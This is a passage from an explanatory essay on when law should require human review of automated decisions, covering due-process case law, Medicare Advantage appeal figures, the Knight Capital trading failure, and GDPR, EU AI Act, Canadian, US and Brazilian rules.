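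Hd is also hard to measure. When an agency pays an ineligible person, that person still has the money, so adding up everyone's gains and losses would leave most of the payment out. Taxpayers would reasonably object to leaving it out, since they didn't agree to the loss either.

### What the three factors leave out

Jerry Mashaw's *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) criticised the test within months of the decision. Mashaw thought the Court was doing utilitarian arithmetic incompletely and without saying so. Under the test, a hearing has value only for the errors it prevents. Mashaw listed other things people have wanted from fair procedure, including respect for the dignity of the person affected, equal treatment, and keeping to traditional forms. Dignity is a reason why someone whose income is stopped by letter may reasonably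 want to be heard by a person, even if the hearing will change nothing.

Like the earlier objection to letting a machine decide alone, this applies whether or not the decision is right. It also leaves open who should bear the loss before the hearing.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that the *Mathews* test compares costs and benefits badly when a program makes the decisions. Hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. An expert who had examined the program could correct them, but the test would probably not require one, because working out what a program does has a high fixed cost and the benefit comes in small amounts over many cases.

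Suppose an expert charges $60,000 to discover that the landlord's software counts dismissed eviction cases as evictions. No single applicant with $3,000 at stake would get that expense approved. But the fault harms 300 people, who lose $900,000 in total, and splitting the expert's fee among them would cost each person $200.

A court could avoid the problem without abandoning the test. *Mathews* says that the risk of error in "the generality of cases" should shape procedure, so a judge could count all 300 losses. But claims mostly arrive one at a time, and the officer who hears the first can't see the other 299. Citron therefore proposed that the agency investigate the quality of its own systems, as a partial replacement for arguments between two sides at a hearing.

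*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process, because the second *Mathews* factor is the risk of error, and an agency that has never measured that risk can't say what it is. The paper also argues that a few plaintiffs like Eldridge can't police systems that decide at this scale. It proposes that agencies measure whether staff or software makes more mistakes, without assuming that staff make fewer. In 2023, US agencies handled nearly half of their refusals of food assistance improperly or without adequate notice.

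Evaluation would measure the error rate regardless of who appeals, while the parties in *Mathews* could only argue about it.

Courts applied these rules to an algorithm in Idaho. The state used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. In 2011 many budgets fell, and the state's letters to recipients didn't explain why. Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

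Federal rules require Medicaid hearings to meet the standards of *Goldberg*. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets based on such letters, because people cannot contest a number without knowing how it was calculated. In 2016 the trial court held that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Richard Eppink, one of the lawyers, later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because of errors and built the formula on the rest.

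The case succeeded partly because it covered around 4,000 people, so the lawyers could justify paying experts to analyse the formula in detail. The temporary order also mattered, because the litigation took more than four years to reach a ruling on the formula. Without the order, the people in the programme would have borne the cuts throughout.

### Appeals against Medicare Advantage refusals

Private companies seldom have to give anyone a hearing before a decision takes effect. Medicare Advantage insurers, for example, are private firms that cover older and disabled Americans in place of the government's own Medicare scheme. They usually require doctors to request approval before providing expensive care, such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy. The insurer can therefore check the request before it spends anything, but the patient gets a review only after a refusal, and only if she or her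 doctor appeals.

Some of these insurers use AI to assess requests. The published figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff, so they are better evidence of how review on request works than of the software's quality.

Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy research group KFF. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those, so appeals changed about 9% of all refusals.

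KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) used 2025 figures that the largest insurers had to post on their own websites, excluding prescription drugs. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed, as Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* (2026) reported. Appeals were again rare. The insurers only have to publish percentages, as Healthcare Dive pointed out, so nobody can add up how many patients this affected. The earlier figures were compiled differently, which may account for the entire change in the reversal rate from 80.7% to 67%.

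A high success rate on appeal suggests that reviewers are willing to overrule the first decision, but it doesn't show how many errors they catch, because they only see the cases that people appeal. The catch rate of review on request is the share of wrongly refused patients who appeal, multiplied by the share of those who win. If 10% appeal and 80% of them win, the system corrects 8% of its errors, and patients bear the other 92%.

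Nobody appealed 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, so any errors among them went uncorrected. If those refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 2.9 million of them denied approval for care that the insurer should have covered. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because the appealed cases aren't a random sample. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the treatment matters a lot, when she has handled appeals before, and when she expects to win. A patient whose plan plainly doesn't cover the treatment may not bother. KFF also notes that the first request may have lacked a document, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse it.

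Selection can also work in the other direction, because someone who is very ill or doesn't understand the letter may give up on a strong case.

A random sample avoids this problem. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had experts examine the files of 250 randomly sampled refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. HHS OIG found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, far below the rate at which insurers reverse refusals on appeal.

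If 13% of the refusals in 2024 were also wrong, there were about 530,000 errors. Appeals reversed around 380,000 refusals. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, about 150,000 wrong refusals went uncorrected. The number is higher if some refusals were reversed only because missing paperwork was supplied. The appeal figures are therefore compatible with anything from about 150,000 to nearly 3 million uncorrected errors, so the success rate alone could be used to support very different conclusions.

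Appeal rates also differ widely between insurers. In the 2024 data, people appealed 1.6% of refusals by Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% of refusals by CVS Health. Centene reversed 95.5% of its appealed refusals. Either it was refusing many requests it should have approved, or its process kept producing incomplete requests. In both cases, the patients who did not appeal bore most of the harm, and those who won still waited for treatment.

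### When the wait does the harm

Daniel Susser's *Decision Time* (2022), a paper on the ethics of algorithmic speed, distinguishes a decision's duration (how long it takes to reach) from its timing (when it intervenes in the activity it judges). Automation shortens the duration but does not determine the timing. A landlord whose software scores an applicant in five seconds can reject her immediately or hold the result until someone has read it the next morning.

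Susser also argues that faster decisions can shift costs instead of removing them, as Robodebt did when it left people to find their old payslips.

Delay also shifts costs. In the example with 10,000 rejections, checking every rejection before it took effect produced a net gain of $22 per case, but the only delay cost counted was the landlord's $10. If waiting for the check costs each applicant more than $22, prior review makes everyone together worse off. An applicant who is paying $70 a night for a motel spends more than that on the first night. Nearly all of the 9,600 people whom the landlord was right to reject gain nothing from the check and would rather hear "no" today so that they can apply elsewhere.

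The cost of delay matters much less if reviewers check only the 2,000 doubtful rejections. The net gain from checking those was $253 per case, so review would still be worthwhile if it kept each applicant in a motel for three nights.

When the number of cases suddenly grows, delays can do more harm than errors. Ho and colleagues report that during the pandemic some US states received up to 33 times their normal number of unemployment claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but it got only 42% more. For much of 2020, over a third of applicants nationally waited more than a month for their first payment. Requiring a human to check every claim would have left more people without an income. Laws that require human review only for refusals avoid part of this delay, because approvals can go out at once.

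Delay may also endanger people who have nothing to do with the decision. *Goldberg* acknowledged that officials may seize food unfit to eat, or mislabelled vitamins, and hold the hearing later. The owner bears the loss in the meantime, even if the food turns out to be fine, because people might otherwise eat it before the hearing. So the principle behind *Goldberg* is closer to Posner's formula, with harm to the public counted against delay, and doesn't require a hearing first in every case.

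### Securities trading, where nobody can check in time

Some systems act too fast for either kind of review. In late July 2012 a technician at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, the eighth server still held code that the firm had stopped using years earlier, and incoming orders activated that code on the morning of 1 August. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of its own. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with positions worth over $6.6 billion. The firm lost more than $460 million.

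Knight was making about 1,500 trades a second. If checking each trade took 30 seconds, Knight would have needed over 44,000 reviewers working at once to keep up.

Knight did have people watching. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The tool that displayed the firm's positions relied entirely on staff to notice a problem. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse.

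A limit that people had chosen in advance could have worked. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once.

The SEC had already required this kind of control in the market access rule it adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to set credit or capital limits in advance and block orders that would exceed them. Their systems must also reject orders that are too large, too far from the market price or apparent duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight, the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, paid $12 million. EU rules on algorithmic trading add an explicit shut-off control,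 which lets a firm immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

These arrangements still rely on human judgement, but a person exercises it in advance by choosing a limit that applies to thousands of orders at once. If the limit is too low, it will block legitimate trades, which is the equivalent of a wrongful override, and if it is too high, it will stop the system only after a great deal of damage.

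Knight is an odd case for the argument about outside parties because it bore most of the loss itself. It had a strong financial reason to connect that limit and didn't. This counts somewhat against relying on liability alone, though a legal duty was also in force and didn't prevent the accident. Outsiders were affected too. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some investors sold for less than they otherwise would have, and others got a better price than they should have. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks.

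Agencies and landlords could borrow the idea. A benefits agency that normally ends 200 people's payments a week could set its software to pause at 400 until someone has reviewed a sample. A limit like this might have stopped Michigan's fraud software early, if the agency had been willing to stop it. But volume limits catch only sudden changes. They would miss a program that has misread dismissed eviction cases since its first day, because its rejection rate would be steady, and they would miss an error in a single file, because it is too small to trigger a pause.

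### Acting provisionally

A decision-maker that has to act before anyone can check may still be able to choose an action it can undo. Banks do this when they hold a suspicious payment, because they can release it later, whereas money that reaches a criminal's account is usually gone within hours. Since October 2024, UK payment firms that reasonably suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days. The firm has to tell the customer and is liable for any interest and charges she incurs because of the delay. If the payment was genuine, the firm therefore bears part of her loss from the delay.

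US law on background reports treats job applicants and rental applicants differently. An employer who plans to reject someone because of a report must first give her a copy, so that she can point out mistakes while the job is still open. A landlord only has to tell an applicant that he has rejected her because of the report. The same wrong court record may appear in both reports, but the law gives only the job applicant a chance to correct it in time.

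The landlord could adopt the employer's procedure voluntarily. He would send the rejection at once but call it provisional, identify the record it was based on, and hold the flat for a day in case the applicant objects. A person would then review only the objections. This is roughly what *Goldberg* required for welfare, except that the landlord would hold the flat instead of continuing payments.

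The comparison below uses the earlier figures plus invented response rates. If the check comes after the rejection, suppose 20% of wrongly rejected applicants and 5% of the others ask for it, and a correction recovers only half the loss because the flat is often already taken. If the rejection is provisional, suppose 60% of the first group and 10% of the second object, and a correction prevents the whole loss.

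| | Reviews | Errors caught | Net gain to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check every rejection first | 10,000 | 240 | $220,000 |
| Check afterwards, on request | 560 | 48 | $52,000 |
| Provisional rejection, one day to object | 1,200 | 144 | $308,000 |

Provisional rejection does best on these numbers because applicants' objections show the landlord which files to review, at no cost to him. Everyone also hears immediately and can start looking elsewhere. However, it catches fewer errors than checking every file, since it misses wrongly rejected applicants who didn't object, perhaps because they were at work all day or couldn't read the notice.

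The provisional procedure is better than checking every file first only if more than about 48% of wrongly rejected people respond. If only 11.5% did, the same share as Medicare Advantage refusals that people appeal, the provisional procedure would lose about $57,000, because the landlord would hold 10,000 flats for a day to correct fewer than 30 errors. A duty to give people time to object is therefore worth little without a notice they can understand and an easy way to answer it.

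Who bears the loss during the wait also affects how long the wait lasts. When Eldridge sued, disabled workers waited 10 or 11 months for a decision after they asked for a hearing, and the agency paid them nothing in the meantime, so it had no financial reason to hurry. If an agency has to keep paying until the hearing, it saves money by holding the hearing sooner. In 1970, the U.S. Supreme Court told New York that it could limit the cost of providing hearings before a decision took effect by holding them promptly.

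## What triggers human review in general laws on automated decisions

*Goldberg* and *Mathews* each settled, after a lawsuit, how much procedure one kind of benefit required. A general law on automated decisions must specify in advance which of millions of decisions a person must review, so it needs a trigger, a feature of a decision that makes review mandatory. The argument from error costs suggests requiring human review wherever the decision-maker benefits from the speed and other people suffer from the mistakes. None of the laws below uses this test directly. Lawmakers chose features that are easier to observe, such as how much a decision affects someone, whether that person agreed to it, and whether it can be undone.

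The duty also varies. The paper *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of the machine beforehand, and a ban on using machines for certain decisions. It lists the African Union, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed some version of a right to a human decision, often only in ethics guidelines.

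### The size of the effect

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR doesn't define "significant", but one of its recitals (explanatory notes at the start of an EU law) gives two examples: automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment with no human involvement.

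A wrongly rejected tenant who loses $3,000 would probably pass this test, which ignores the landlord's own $200 loss. Ignoring the decision-maker's loss does limited harm, because a decision-maker that bears most of the loss itself will usually pay for review anyway, and a legal duty then costs it little. The size of the effect on the person is therefore a fair proxy for the loss to outsiders, as long as the outsider is the person the decision is about. A rejected tenant's children also end up in worse housing, but they probably have no right of their own under Article 22.

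Whether Article 22 applies also doesn't depend on the error rate. It would still apply if only one in 1,000 of the landlord's rejections were wrong instead of one in 25, even though checking each rejection would cost about $55 and save everyone together about $2.

Small losses don't trigger the rule, even when many people bear them. Software that overcharges two million customers by €5 each takes €10 million in total, but it doesn't significantly affect any one of them. This gap is reasonable in a rule about human review because having a person check every bill would be wasteful, but someone should still monitor the software.

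The leading case on Article 22 is the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

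SafeRent defended its tenant scores in the same way. If courts accept this defence, the rule doesn't cover the scoring company, because it doesn't make the decision, and the lender can't explain a score that it didn't calculate. The CJEU prevented this by holding that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

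Neither company bears much of the applicant's loss if the score is wrong. The lender loses the profit on one loan and can lend the money to somebody else, and SCHUFA presumably gets paid for its report either way. So the ruling fits the argument from error costs well. It puts duties on the company that can most easily find the error, much as Calabresi would have recommended. The CJEU relied instead on the danger that companies would circumvent the rule, and on the rule's purpose of protecting people from the particular risks of automated processing. The court mentioned errors and discrimination among those risks, but gave no weight to who profits from the speed.

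The ruling is also awkward because a person at SCHUFA can correct a score, but only the lender can grant the loan, and by then the lender may have lost interest in the applicant. SCHUFA's duties now depend partly on how lenders use its scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that whether a score counts as a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions applied, and that the judges relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. If a lender departs from the score in a fifth of cases, the score might not count as a decision, although most people given a wrong score would still lose the loan because of it.

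Because of the word "solely", a company can also try to avoid the law by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. Courts have resisted this. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in cutting off several drivers whom its software suspected of fraud, so the decisions counted as automated. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how Uber drivers used GDPR requests for their own data to defend their rights. Drivers lose their income when they are cut off, whereas Uber can usually send the passenger another car.

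The UK kept the test of a significant effect but changed what it triggers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision-maker may now generally let software make significant decisions alone if it tells people about them and gives them a chance to respond, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which should make it harder to avoid these rules by adding a symbolic check.

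In effect, the UK moved from requiring human involvement before a decision to requiring it afterwards if somebody asks. A refused borrower therefore bears the interim loss and gets no review unless she suspects a mistake. Parliament kept stricter conditions for significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. That distinction must rest on privacy and discrimination, because an error that came from a borrower's medical record harms her no more than one that came from her bank statement.

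### Consent and contract

Under Article 22's three exceptions, a company may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the article requires only "suitable measures", but the CJEU interpreted these as including at least the same rights.

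The exceptions therefore delay human involvement rather than remove it. A person must take part before the decision unless an exception applies, in which case software can refuse a loan at once and the applicant has to ask for human review and wait. If she consented to this, she bears the loss in the meantime, so it matters a good deal whether her consent was a real choice.

The GDPR sets a fairly high standard for consent. Consent must be free, so it doesn't count if someone can't refuse without suffering for it. If a landlord turned away everyone who declined automated screening, the consent of those who accepted would probably be invalid. But a landlord could rely on consent if applicants had a real choice between an automated answer in five seconds and an answer from a person the next day. This is close to the earlier idea that a choice matters morally only if choosing differently could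 have reduced the risk.

The GDPR also requires the company to tell the applicant about the logic involved and the likely consequences, but its list doesn't include how often the software is wrong. She therefore can't tell whether her chance of a wrongful rejection is 1%, which may be worth accepting for an immediate answer, or 20%, which probably isn't.

The contract exception is easier for a company to use, because the applicant only has to agree to the contract. But it's hard to say when an automated decision is "necessary". In 2018 guidance, the EU's data protection authorities gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't realistically sort them without software. On that reading, the exception applies when human decisions would be expensive for the decision-maker. The harm to good candidates whom the software rejects isn't directly part of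 the test.

The European Commission wants to loosen this exception. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. Its new Article 22 would allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then justify automation by designing a business that depends on it. EDRi (2026) also objects that the proposal abandons the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions.

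The objection seems right about incentives. A lender that employs nobody to read applications chose to make automation necessary for its contracts because it keeps the savings. But the duty to provide a human on request would remain, so the change would mainly affect when a person gets involved.

The proposed change to Article 22 may never become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, had dropped the change from a draft early in 2026. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* mentions no change to the article. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before the two could negotiate, according to The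 Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. In November, Turki reported on a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Commission's package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. As of December 2026, the original Article 22 still applies.

By contrast, California lets a business automate decisions unless the person objects. From 1 January 2027, its regulations require businesses to tell people before using software for a "significant decision" and to let them opt out. Significant decisions include those about housing, loans, education, jobs and healthcare. *Reminder* (2026), by the law firm Taft, notes that businesses will in practice need a second process, without the software, for anyone who opts out.

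A business can offer an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The same conditions determine whether a business counts as automating the decision. Mary Louis's management company, which told her that it couldn't override her score, would not have met these conditions.

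Most businesses will probably prefer the appeal, because only people who lose and then complain will use it. This isn't necessarily worse for applicants. Suppose 20,000 people apply to the landlord, his software would reject 10,000 of them, 400 wrongly, and 5% of all applicants opt out at random. Staff then decide 1,000 applications from scratch, including about 20 that the software would have wrongly rejected. If the staff are as good as the earlier reviewer, they accept 12 of those 20. In the earlier example, review on request corrected 48 errors. Each correction came too late to recover more than half the loss, but together they were worth twice as much as the 12 under the opt-out.

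An opt-out works better if the people at risk know who they are. If 100 of the 300 good applicants with dismissed eviction cases opted out, staff would accept about 60 of them. But those applicants would have to know that the software misreads their cases, and a landlord who knew enough to warn them could correct the fault instead.

California makes a further exception for hiring. An employer that uses software to assess applicants' ability to do the job doesn't have to offer them an opt-out or an appeal if the software works for the employer's purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' briefings, warns that employers read this exception too broadly, since they must still give applicants a notice and an explanation.

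This is one of the few rules here that depend on whether the software works, but it measures success by the employer's purpose. A tool that selects 50 excellent people from 5,000 applicants works well for the employer even if it turns away 500 others who would have been just as good. The employer has no vacancies for them, so it has no reason to count those errors. Some of the 500 would have been rejected anyway because there were too few jobs, but an applicant who is rejected at every company because of the same software fault has a real complaint, and the exception leaves her without human review.

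### Dependence and reversibility

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the argument from error costs. It imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including those listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, public benefits, credit scores, policing and border control. The annex doesn't name tenant screening by private landlords, but a tool that calculates an applicant's credit score may be covered under credit scores.

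Article 7(2) contains the criteria that the Commission must consider before it adds uses to the list. Several of them concern the position of the people whom a system could harm:

- whether they depend on the outcome because they can't reasonably opt out of it
- whether there is an imbalance of power between them and the organisation that uses the system, for example in knowledge or economic circumstances
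- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- how large and how likely the benefits are, for individuals or for society

The first two are practical signs that a person never accepted the risk. The third concerns the interim loss, and the fourth lets the Commission weigh the harm against what automation achieves. A rejected tenant would easily satisfy the first two in a town where every landlord uses similar software.

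Another criterion is whether existing EU law already offers effective redress, not counting claims for damages. A law that made landlords compensate everyone they wrongly rejected would therefore not weigh against adding tenant screening to the list. This exclusion is hard to defend in terms of error costs, because the UK's refunds for payment fraud show that compensation can change how careful a company is. It makes more sense if the aim is to protect rights that money can't replace. Under the same article, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easy to correct.

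These criteria guide the Commission when it changes the list. They don't apply to individual cases, so a bank can't escape its duties by showing that its customers could easily have gone elsewhere. None of the criteria concerns whether the organisation using the system bears part of the harm. If two companies use the same hiring tool and only one pays a rejected candidate's costs when the tool is wrong, the AI Act treats them alike.

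Once a system counts as high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

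Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but it generally doesn't require a person to check each decision. A bank could have a small team that monitors the pattern of refusals and can halt the software. An applicant with a one-off mistake in her file would have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR for human review.

Remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in a video against a database, is the exception. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate, but a false match is likely to do the most harm in those areas.

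If the police arrest the wrong man, he loses his liberty and perhaps his job, while the officers lose some time. If two reviewers each catch 60% of false matches and judge independently, only 16% get past both. The word "separately" in a review requirement is therefore important. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter in a shop's video. A security contractor had also picked him out of a photo line-up, but she had seen the shoplifter only in that video. Two people who look at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake, so the share of false matches that get past both is probably much higher than 16%.

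Nobody has to follow these rules yet. The duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to the delay on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, and its final adoption came on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The delay spares companies the cost of oversight for 16 months. During that time, the people these systems assess bear any errors that oversight would have prevented, except where another law protects them.

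### Impact levels in Canada and the United States

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to federal agencies, grades decisions on four levels instead of dividing them into significant and insignificant ones. The table uses the directive's text as it stood in 2024.

| Level | Likely impact | Duration | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
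| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | Moderate | Probably reversible, short-term | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | High | Hard to reverse, ongoing | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible, perpetual | A human | The Treasury Board |

Other duties also increase with the system's level. At least one expert must review a level II system before it starts, and at least two must review a level IV system. The government has since revised the directive's wording. For example, its Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2024) would require departments to approve the impact assessment as well as complete and publish it.

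A graded duty makes sense because review is more valuable when an error would do more harm. At levels III and IV, where a later correction would come too late, a person must decide before the department acts. The directive also covers software that only assists an official, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. A department can't avoid the impact assessment by having an official sign off on each result.

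An official decision may be reversible even when its consequences are not. If an agency wrongly stops a woman's benefits, the harm looks reversible and short-term because the agency can restart them and pay what it owes. The U.S. Supreme Court used much the same reasoning in ruling against George Eldridge, whose family had meanwhile lost its home. A system whose decisions are easy to reverse may therefore belong at level III because of their consequences.

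Departments determine the level with a questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire covers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests and on ecosystems, as well as how long the decision lasts and how reversible it is. Level III begins at a score just above 50%. A department that has taken enough precautions can deduct 15% from its score, so a project that scores 58% can drop to level II, where no human has to make the decision.

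Rewarding precautions is reasonable, since better testing lowers the error rate and makes review less valuable. But the department answering the questions is also the one that wants to save staff time. Like the landlord who estimates how much a wrongful rejection harms an applicant, it has a reason to choose the lower answer when two are plausible. The duty to publish the results limits this problem somewhat, because outsiders can check whether the department seems to have answered honestly.

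The United States has no general federal law of this kind for private companies. For federal agencies, a White House budget office memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This definition resembles the CJEU's test of whether a lender draws strongly on a score. Both cover systems even when a person formally approves the output.

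Under the current memorandum, agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them, and arrange suitable human oversight. They must also give people timely human review and a chance to appeal negative effects "when appropriate". That qualification gives agencies wide discretion, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements in some circumstances. The 2024 memorandum also required agencies to let people opt out where practicable, but the current one doesn't.

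The memorandum wouldn't have covered Michigan's fraud software or Idaho's care budgets, because state agencies ran both. This is a large gap, since states administer many of the benefits that poorer Americans depend on. Several states are filling part of it with laws that apply to companies. Colorado's replacement for its AI Act, for instance, applies even when a person genuinely reviews the software's output, as long as the output materially influences the decision.

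### Dignity, discrimination and accountability

Laws meant to correct misallocated error costs would probably look different. The duty to review would also cover careless human decisions, since a leasing agent who skims applications makes mistakes at the applicants' expense too. It would exempt organisations that already compensate people for their errors, and it would depend on how often the system is wrong. Apart from California's exception for hiring tools that work and the reward for testing in Canada's score, the laws above have few of these features.

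Singling out software is partly defensible. One faulty rule can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, and each extra automated decision costs so little that the organisation has little reason to stop and check. But a large agency that gives its clerks a bad manual can do nearly as much damage, as happened when Michigan's staff averaged people's wages.

The history of Article 22 suggests a different motive, a concern for dignity and accountability. A French law of 1978 prohibited courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated processing that described their personality. It also barred public bodies and private organisations from using such processing as the sole basis for such a decision. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995. In its first draft, the Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in important decisions about themselves. In a later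 draft, it worried that officials would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective answer and so abandon their responsibility.

Concern about discrimination explains why the EU and the UK have special rules for sensitive data. The error-cost argument doesn't depend on that concern, but errors concentrated on one group are still relevant to it, because those people then bear far more than their share of the risk. Accountability explains why a named Canadian official must approve a level III system. It also explains much of the SCHUFA judgment, without which nobody would have had to explain the score.

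However, these explanations overlap with the error-cost argument. Under the recital on Article 22, companies should correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of errors. A person who can't find out why a bank refused her can't discover a mistake either, so requiring somebody to explain the decision also makes errors more costly to the company that made them. The error-cost argument therefore supports parts of these laws, although legislators did not adopt it.

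The different motives matter when someone proposes to change a law. If a rule exists only to reduce errors, a company that proves its software is more accurate than its staff has a good case for an exemption, but that proof is irrelevant to a rule that protects a person's interest in being heard by another person. *The right to human decision* points out that it is no longer always clear which decisions a human has made. Software that drafts a reviewer's reasons will make this even less clear.

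### Brazil's veto

The clearest official statement about the cost of human review came from Brazil, whose government rejected the requirement. The country's 2018 data protection law originally gave people the right to ask a natural person to review a decision made solely by software. President Michel Temer removed the words "natural person" that December, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, and added that the data protection authority should consider an organisation's size and the volume of data it handled when setting the details.

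President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the new paragraph in July 2019. He argued that the requirement would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable and would affect how lenders assess credit risk. In his view, this would make consumer credit scarcer and more expensive, which would in turn affect inflation and monetary policy. Congress let the veto stand. Brazilians can still request a review, but the law doesn't require a human to do it, so a company may arguably have another program check the first program's decision.

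The veto message gives serious weight to the cost of review, which few of the other texts do, and identifies who might pay it. If lenders pass the cost on, borrowers bear it, including those the software treated correctly. Justice Black made a similar point about welfare in his *Goldberg* dissent.

But the message probably exaggerates the expense, and the effect it claims on inflation seems far-fetched. Under Congress's proposal, a lender would have had to pay for a human review only when a refused applicant asked for one. If a lender refused 100,000 people a year, 3% of them asked for a review, and each review cost $50, the lender would pay $150,000, or $1.50 for each person refused. A start-up with few staff might still struggle, but the paragraph allowed the authority to set lighter duties for small companies.

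The veto message also leaves out the people whom software would wrongly refuse and what a refusal costs them. If the reviewer found errors in 10% of those 3,000 requests and each correction saved an applicant $1,000, review would be worth $300,000 to applicants, twice what it cost the lender. If the reviewer found errors in fewer than 5% of the requests, the veto would have been right on these numbers. The message gave no figure for the error rate or for the savings from a correction.

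## Rules that require a human only for decisions against a person

Lawmakers can reduce the cost of human review by requiring it only for refusals. If software had been allowed to approve Medicare Advantage requests in 2024 but only doctors could refuse them, doctors would have had to read 4.1 million files instead of nearly 53 million, and most patients would have received an answer immediately.

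This design assumes that wrong approvals do less harm to outsiders than wrong refusals. For a health insurer, that is roughly right:

| | The policy covers the treatment | The policy doesn't cover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Insurer approves** | Right decision | Wrong approval: the insurer pays for treatment it didn't owe |
| **Insurer refuses** | Wrong refusal: the patient goes without, pays for it herself or waits for an appeal | Right decision |

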